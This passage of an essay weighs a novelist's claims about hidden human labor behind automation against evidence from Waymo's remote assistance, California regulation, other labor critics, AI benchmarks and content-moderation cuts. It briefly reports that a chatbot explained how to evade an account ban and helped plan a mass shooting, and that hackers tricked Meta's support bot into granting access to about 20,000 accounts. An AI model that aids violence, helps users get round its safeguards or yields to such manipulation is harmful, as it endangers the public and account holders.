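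Waymo maintains in *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement issued on the day of the letter, that its agents advise the cars but don't control them. The agents don't watch a car continuously, although McNeil implied that they do when she wrote that workers monitor it. They answer a question, usually within seconds, and move on to another car. The software can reject a suggestion it classifies as unsafe. All the companies made this last point, but it did not persuade Senator Markey's office, because a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on it. If the software follows bad advice, the person who gave it has had a good deal of influence over the car without steering it.

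McNeil also quotes the regulator's approval of the filing, in which it praised "aspects of its operations involving humans". In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025), the phrase ends a list that starts with Waymo's technology and safety practices. Her use of it is fair, since the regulator says Rider Support and Remote Assistance reduce risk. But Waymo was less secretive than McNeil suggests, because it published a detailed explanation of remote assistance in 2024. The public did not know how many workers there were or where they were.

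### Seventy agents

McNeil believed the cars had too few remote workers watching them, and took the cars that stopped in the wrong places and caused traffic jams as evidence. If that was the problem, she wrote, "there is no software solution", and the company would have to hire more workers.

Waymo told Markey that about 70 Remote Assistance agents are on duty worldwide at a time. Roughly half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines, where they need a valid local driver's license and a clean driving record. McNeil had guessed that the Coco robot's remote workers were in the Philippines, which turned out to be true of about half of Waymo's agents. Waymo's fleet had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty, compared with the 15 to 20 per agent that Cruise reported in 2023. The true load is lighter because some cars are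 always parked or charging.

McNeil rode to a museum in a Waymo that smelled of cigarettes and had crumbs on the seats, and wondered who or what reviews the footage from the cameras inside. In its letter to Markey, Waymo lists checking whether a car is clean and whether anyone is in it among the agents' simpler tasks, which partly answers the question.

The best test of McNeil's claim came less than three months after the essay, on December 20, 2025, when a power failure darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and stay stopped until the agent replies. This worked for the first few hours. Waymo later said, in a post quoted by Stanford CIS, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster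 than the agents could answer them. Cars stopped at intersections added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

Waymo (2026) later told the regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, a total it said includes ordinary traffic delays. After more than 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

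Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The company couldn't handle so many requests from its cars at once. This is very close to McNeil's diagnosis, but her remedy was too narrow. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problem began. Waymo chose a software solution, adding an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer of them. Employing enough people every day to handle the worst evening of the year would be wasteful.

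The remote team's workload looks manageable on ordinary days. Hubbard reports that the team helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 73 an hour. Spread over 70 agents, that would be roughly one stop an hour each, though the agents also serve other states and handle requests from cars that haven't stopped.

Waymo told Markey that better software had reduced the number of requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. But in California the rate of assisted stops stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles from the second quarter to the third, while the fleet drove 18 percent more. Two quarters are too few to refute Waymo, and stops are only some of the requests. If the rate stays flat, however, McNeil will be right that more driving requires more people, and Rivera's worry about workers training their own replacements will be premature, at least for these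 workers.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo answers most criticism with its crash record. By February 2026 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. McNeil dismissed such figures as skewed. She argued that people drive through all kinds of weather and obstacles, while Waymo's cars stayed off freeways and within districts the company had chosen.

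The comparison already accounts for much of this. Waymo told the regulator that it measures its crash rates against human benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeways. If Waymo's own figures exclude them too, avoiding freeways gives it no advantage. Including them would probably make the human drivers look better, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. People driving in the same areas also face the same hills, intersections and rain. McNeil was out of date on the weather, since Waymo's California permit covers rain and fog and excludes only widespread snow or ice.

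Part of her objection still holds. In the same filing, Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, while the human averages include driving in all those conditions. A benchmark matched by area won't fully correct for that, although the gap is so large that selective driving seems unlikely to account for all of it. Waymo also calculated the 90 percent figure itself. The state's count, which includes any contact, however minor, is encouraging too. Hubbard found that Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove more miles.

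McNeil wrote that the cars did not "(yet)" drive on freeways. Waymo later offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused these rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall over the same risk. Freeway rides started again at the end of July.

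On November 5 three cars drove into another construction zone. The next day a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel.

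Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. That is a fair defense of the cars' crash record, but crash counts leave out some dangers. A road worker is in danger when three empty cars drive into the work zone, even if they all miss. The surface-street figures don't show whether Waymo is safe on freeways, and on this evidence it wasn't ready to drive there.

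### A ticket without a driver

McNeil noted that Waymo has a clear policy for passengers who misbehave. Anyone who leaves a mess can expect a $100 cleaning charge, and the company encourages the next rider to report it. She asked who takes the blame when the car does something wrong. L.A. Taco reporter Marina Watanabe had earlier pointed out that when a Waymo runs a stop sign, there is no driver to take responsibility.

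Waymo was already paying parking fines. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave the company 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. The tickets came faster in 2026 than in 2025. Waymo seems able to absorb the fines, which average about $115 a ticket, slightly more than the charge for a dirty seat.

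The gap was in moving violations, and California addressed it with rules adopted in April 2026. Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state DMV can also demand information from manufacturers about violations and risky behavior. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Local officials can also order the cars out of an emergency area.

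For traffic offenses in California, the answer to McNeil's question is the manufacturer. This fits Waymo's claim that its driving system makes every real-time decision, which makes it hard for the company to blame an agent in Arizona or the Philippines. Markey's office raised a harder case, in which an agent gives bad advice and the car follows it. The company would still receive the notice, but the public couldn't learn from it whether the mistake was the software's or a person's.

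The department's power over permits is a stronger threat than a ticket. When freeway rides stopped in the spring, Waymo's weekly trips in California fell, and they didn't reach a new record until September, after the cars had returned to freeways. The November ban will last until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem.

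## How McNeil compares with other labor-focused critics of AI hype

The word "fauxtomation" comes from Taylor's *The Automation Charade* (2018), an essay about fast food, housework and content moderation. The essay appeared in *Failure*, an issue of the technology magazine Logic. Taylor wanted to know who gains when people believe robots are about to take their jobs.

In 2013 American fast-food workers went on strike for pay of $15 an hour. The Employment Policies Institute, a conservative think tank, responded with a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal, claiming that the strikers were fighting technology rather than management and that higher wages would bring more machines. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, made the same threat a few years later. He soon boasted in Forbes that it had come true, because McDonald's was installing self-service kiosks nationwide.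 Taylor watched the company's video of the kiosks and saw very little automation. Customers were doing part of the cashier's job for free by entering their own orders, while employees hovered nearby and carried food to the tables.

Taylor concluded that automation is an ideology as well as a fact. Bosses have always told workers that someone else would do the job for less, and now they can say that a machine would do it for nothing. She took from socialist feminism the idea that capitalism grows by hiding certain kinds of work and refusing to pay for them. She cited *More Work for Mother*, Ruth Cowan's history of household technology, in which electric irons and vacuum cleaners raise standards of cleanliness and add to the chores. Her internet example was content moderation. She wrote that hundreds of thousands of people, many of them in the Philippines and India, kept social media fit to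 look at, while users gave the credit to algorithms.

She accepted that machines replace people. In a passage reprinted in e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she lists Kodak, Blockbuster and countless bank tellers among the casualties. But she disliked the phrase "robots are taking our jobs", because investors choose to buy the robots. She called for a federal job guarantee or a much shorter working week. If mass unemployment came anyway, she wanted collective ownership of the robots and a basic income.

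The kiosk is a weaker example than the moderators. Taylor showed that the work still existed, but a cashier who loses hours to a kiosk loses the same pay whether a machine or a customer does the work instead. Rensi's threat was therefore real, even if "automation" was the wrong name for it.

### How well the machines work

The critics who came after Taylor share her suspicion of the industry's story, but they differ on how much the machines can do. Luke Munn, a media scholar, sounds the most dismissive in *Automation Is a Myth*, but his position is fairly moderate. He grants that machines have changed work, but only piecemeal. The "myth" is the claim that automation runs by itself, arrives everywhere and affects everyone alike. Munn describes a man in China who spends his nights hauling shared bicycles to where commuters will want them, and once has to pull one out of a tree, while customers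 credit the app. Munn thinks full automation will probably never arrive, and that a "digital underclass" does piecework behind the systems claimed to be fully automated. McNeil used almost the same phrase in the Pioneer Works interview, where she said that every application relies on an "AI underclass".

Paris Marx, the podcast host with whom McNeil discussed delivery robots, is much more skeptical of what the machines can do. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, dismisses the idea that AI could escape human control and kill people as science fiction that will never happen. In Marx's view, technology executives promote it because it makes their products look more capable than they are and distracts regulators from present harms. Marx's example of a present harm is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned one of the shooter's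 ChatGPT accounts without telling the police. Citing Mother Jones, Marx writes that the shooter had a second account, on which the chatbot explained how to avoid another ban and helped plan the attack over eight months.

That case is horrifying, but it fits badly with the rest of the argument. A chatbot that can help plan a massacre for eight months is dangerous because it is capable. The charge of salesmanship also doesn't apply to everyone who gives the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. McNeil has made no known public statement on extinction risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, so Marx's view should not be attributed to her.

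The sociologist Alex Hanna comes closer to McNeil's subject. *The AI Con* (2025), which Hanna wrote with the linguist Emily Bender, treats "AI" largely as a marketing term for a mixed collection of software. Hanna used to work at Google and so fails McNeil's old test that critics should never have taken Silicon Valley money. The journalist Brian Merchant interviewed Hanna in September 2026. Introducing the interview in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) asked what had happened to the mass unemployment that AI executives had been forecasting for three years. He wrote that it had "kind of" arrived, but that so far AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them.

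Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in 2026. He uses "centaur" for a person whom a machine assists, and "reverse centaur" for a person who assists the machine, works at its pace and takes the blame for its mistakes. Doctorow also often says that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to fire you and buy an AI that can't do it. The claim that AI can't do your job gets riskier to make with every new model. Doctorow's idea of the reverse centaur doesn't depend on that claim, because a driver whom software watches and hurries all day is no better off if the software is excellent.

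### The people harmed and the people who look away

Munn objects to talk of automation's effects on "humanity" because the damage falls on particular people. His book describes one warehouse where new systems lead to injuries and firings, especially for Black workers, but also push them to organize. Merchant is more concerned with office work, and cites a Glassdoor report that found workers growing steadily more negative about AI just when executives had promised it would make their days easier. Marx's example has little to do with work, since most of the people killed in Tumbler Ridge were students.

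The victims in McNeil's work are mostly people like Teresa, the hidden driver in *Wrong Way*, who had bad jobs long before she was offered one in AI. McNeil differs most from the other critics in her attention to the customer. Taylor thinks people believe in fauxtomation because they aren't curious about how things work, while McNeil suspects that some of them would prefer not to know. In the Pioneer Works interview, she said that fiction often shows how awkward it is to face someone who has what you want, but rarely shows people who have things and would rather not deal with those who have less. She added that parents who don't respect their nanny may behave better in front of a camera than in front of her. If McNeil is right, exposing the hidden workers will not do much good, because the customers were paying to have them hidden.

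This is easier to explore in a novel than in an essay, because a novelist can put the reader in the compartment with Teresa and let the passengers talk. McNeil also wanted to write a book that no technology company could claim as its inspiration, so she made every scene return to the fraud. Claire Evans, who was interviewing her, told her that some clueless chief executive would be citing the novel in ten years anyway. That had already happened to *Sleep Dealer*, Alex Rivera's film about remote-controlled labor.

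McNeil's other advantage is firsthand observation. She took four rides in Arizona and walked behind a delivery robot, which is a small sample, but she learned facts that the companies had not volunteered. By contrast, Taylor's analysis of the kiosks relied on a promotional video, and Munn says the book synthesizes journalism, patents, business reports and workers' testimony.

### Remedies

McNeil's own remedies have little to do with labor. She told Pioneer Works that she did not expect a company the size of Meta to simply fall out of favor. She thought its decline would take antitrust action, or regulation strict enough to make targeted advertising "basically impossible". While she was working on the novel, people still felt that the technology companies had grown too powerful and something had to be done. By October 2023 she thought that idea had stalled, and the nonchalance about generative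 AI worried her.

These measures would hurt Meta, but they would not obviously help moderators. Two smaller companies could hire the same contractor in Phoenix on the same terms, and a ban on targeted advertising would cut the revenue that pays for moderation. The case for antitrust has to be indirect. A company with real competitors might have to keep its safety promises, and a smaller one would have less influence over the laws that govern it.

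The others offer more to workers, though not always in much detail. Munn says that some arrangements of technology and labor "must be entirely redesigned" and that more communal and equal ones are possible. Hanna helped found the Luddite Lab, which gives resources to workers confronting AI in their workplaces. Merchant backs unions and legislators. In the same newsletter, he praised New York City for banning AI from its classrooms up to eighth grade for at least a year, and wondered why the ban wasn't permanent. He also reported that California's union leaders were pressing Governor Gavin Newsom to pass bills protecting workers from surveillance and exploitation. Only Taylor's program would do much for people whose jobs have really disappeared.

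### Fewer people behind the machine

None of this shows how many people automated systems will still require. Suppose a company employs 100 reviewers, then buys software that does the work of 90 and lays those 90 off. What McNeil has written about hidden labor applies to the ten who remain, but the company's claim to have automated the work is also mostly true.

McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that AI's failures "always come back to human labor." Her point about training data doesn't help predict whether a job will survive, because people will have produced that data however capable AI becomes. The number of people needed to cover for a system's failures depends on how often it fails, and AI has been improving quickly.

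The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of this because it uses the sort of work that labor critics write about. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A critic could have said that AI agents were almost useless as freelancers when the index was introduced, but not after the later result.

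At a success rate of 41.3 percent, a client who gave the model 100 projects could expect about 59 to fall short, and someone would have to find out which ones. That checking is the kind of human labor McNeil describes, and it may be dull. But checking a piece of work usually takes less time than making it, so pointing to this labor leaves most of the objection unanswered.

Companies can also overestimate what AI will do for them. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60 percent under a plan called Project OT. Meta canceled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered.

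### Moderators since 2025

Content moderation is the fairest test of McNeil's views because she made a prediction about it. She told Pioneer Works that AI "probably will never be reliable enough" to remove something like images of child exploitation with the necessary efficiency. She said it could do "a little bit", but the risks were so great that Facebook and Google would always have some humans doing the work.

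In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on the outside vendors that employ many of its moderators. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, where Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report from June that AI was already handling half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. Although the headline refers to staff, the article is about tasks, and the target applies only to specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace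 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Within those formats, if the volume and the time per task stayed the same, reducing the human share from half to a tenth would cut human work by four fifths.

"A little bit" is therefore badly out of date. Her claim that some humans would remain has held up better. Meta says people will keep making the riskiest decisions, such as hearing appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled and reporting crimes to the police, which would include some child exploitation cases. Child exploitation was an odd example for McNeil to choose, because software has matched uploads against databases of known abuse images since 2009. New images are harder to detect, and a wrong report can lead the police to investigate an innocent parent. Meta published no test result for this category, so her "probably never" has not been refuted, but it seems likely to prove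 wrong.

Part of the change may also come from Meta moderating less. In 2025 it limited its proactive enforcement to illegal content and the most severe violations, partly to reduce mistakes. A company that looks for fewer kinds of violations needs fewer reviewers, even if its software hasn't improved.

TikTok has said less about its systems, and its job cuts have been more visible. It laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025, and The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports another round in July 2026 that also affected Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. TikTok did not answer questions about how many people in Singapore were affected. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports a planned net loss of about 300 jobs in Dublin, after counting 320 new posts.

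Some content moderation work is moving rather than disappearing. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, found that cuts in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the platforms were shifting part of the work elsewhere while turning to AI. This is the best recent evidence for Taylor and McNeil's argument. When a company closes a team in Dublin, announces a turn to AI and sends some of the reviewing abroad, the public hears about the AI but not the relocated work. Without headcounts for each country, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction is real.

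The critics can also point to what happens to the remaining jobs. Meta says that experts will design, train, oversee and evaluate its systems. People will still do this work, but they are unlikely to be the contract workers McNeil wrote about in 2022. Supervision matters because AI makes new kinds of mistakes. Hutchinson notes that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

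Moderation itself may become a worse job, though this is less certain. If software handles the easy cases, moderators may spend the whole day on the worst ones. Meta says AI will instead take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare moderators some of the images that make the work so damaging. When McNeil wrote that Facebook might have to shut down for its moderators' sake, she did not consider that it might get rid of them and keep operating.

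Some of those workers evidently don't see this as a rescue. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, Elton (2026) reports that moderators fired by TikTok are fighting back. McNeil's advice to ask moderators what they want applies to them too, though they will struggle to get better pay and health insurance from TikTok now that it no longer employs them.
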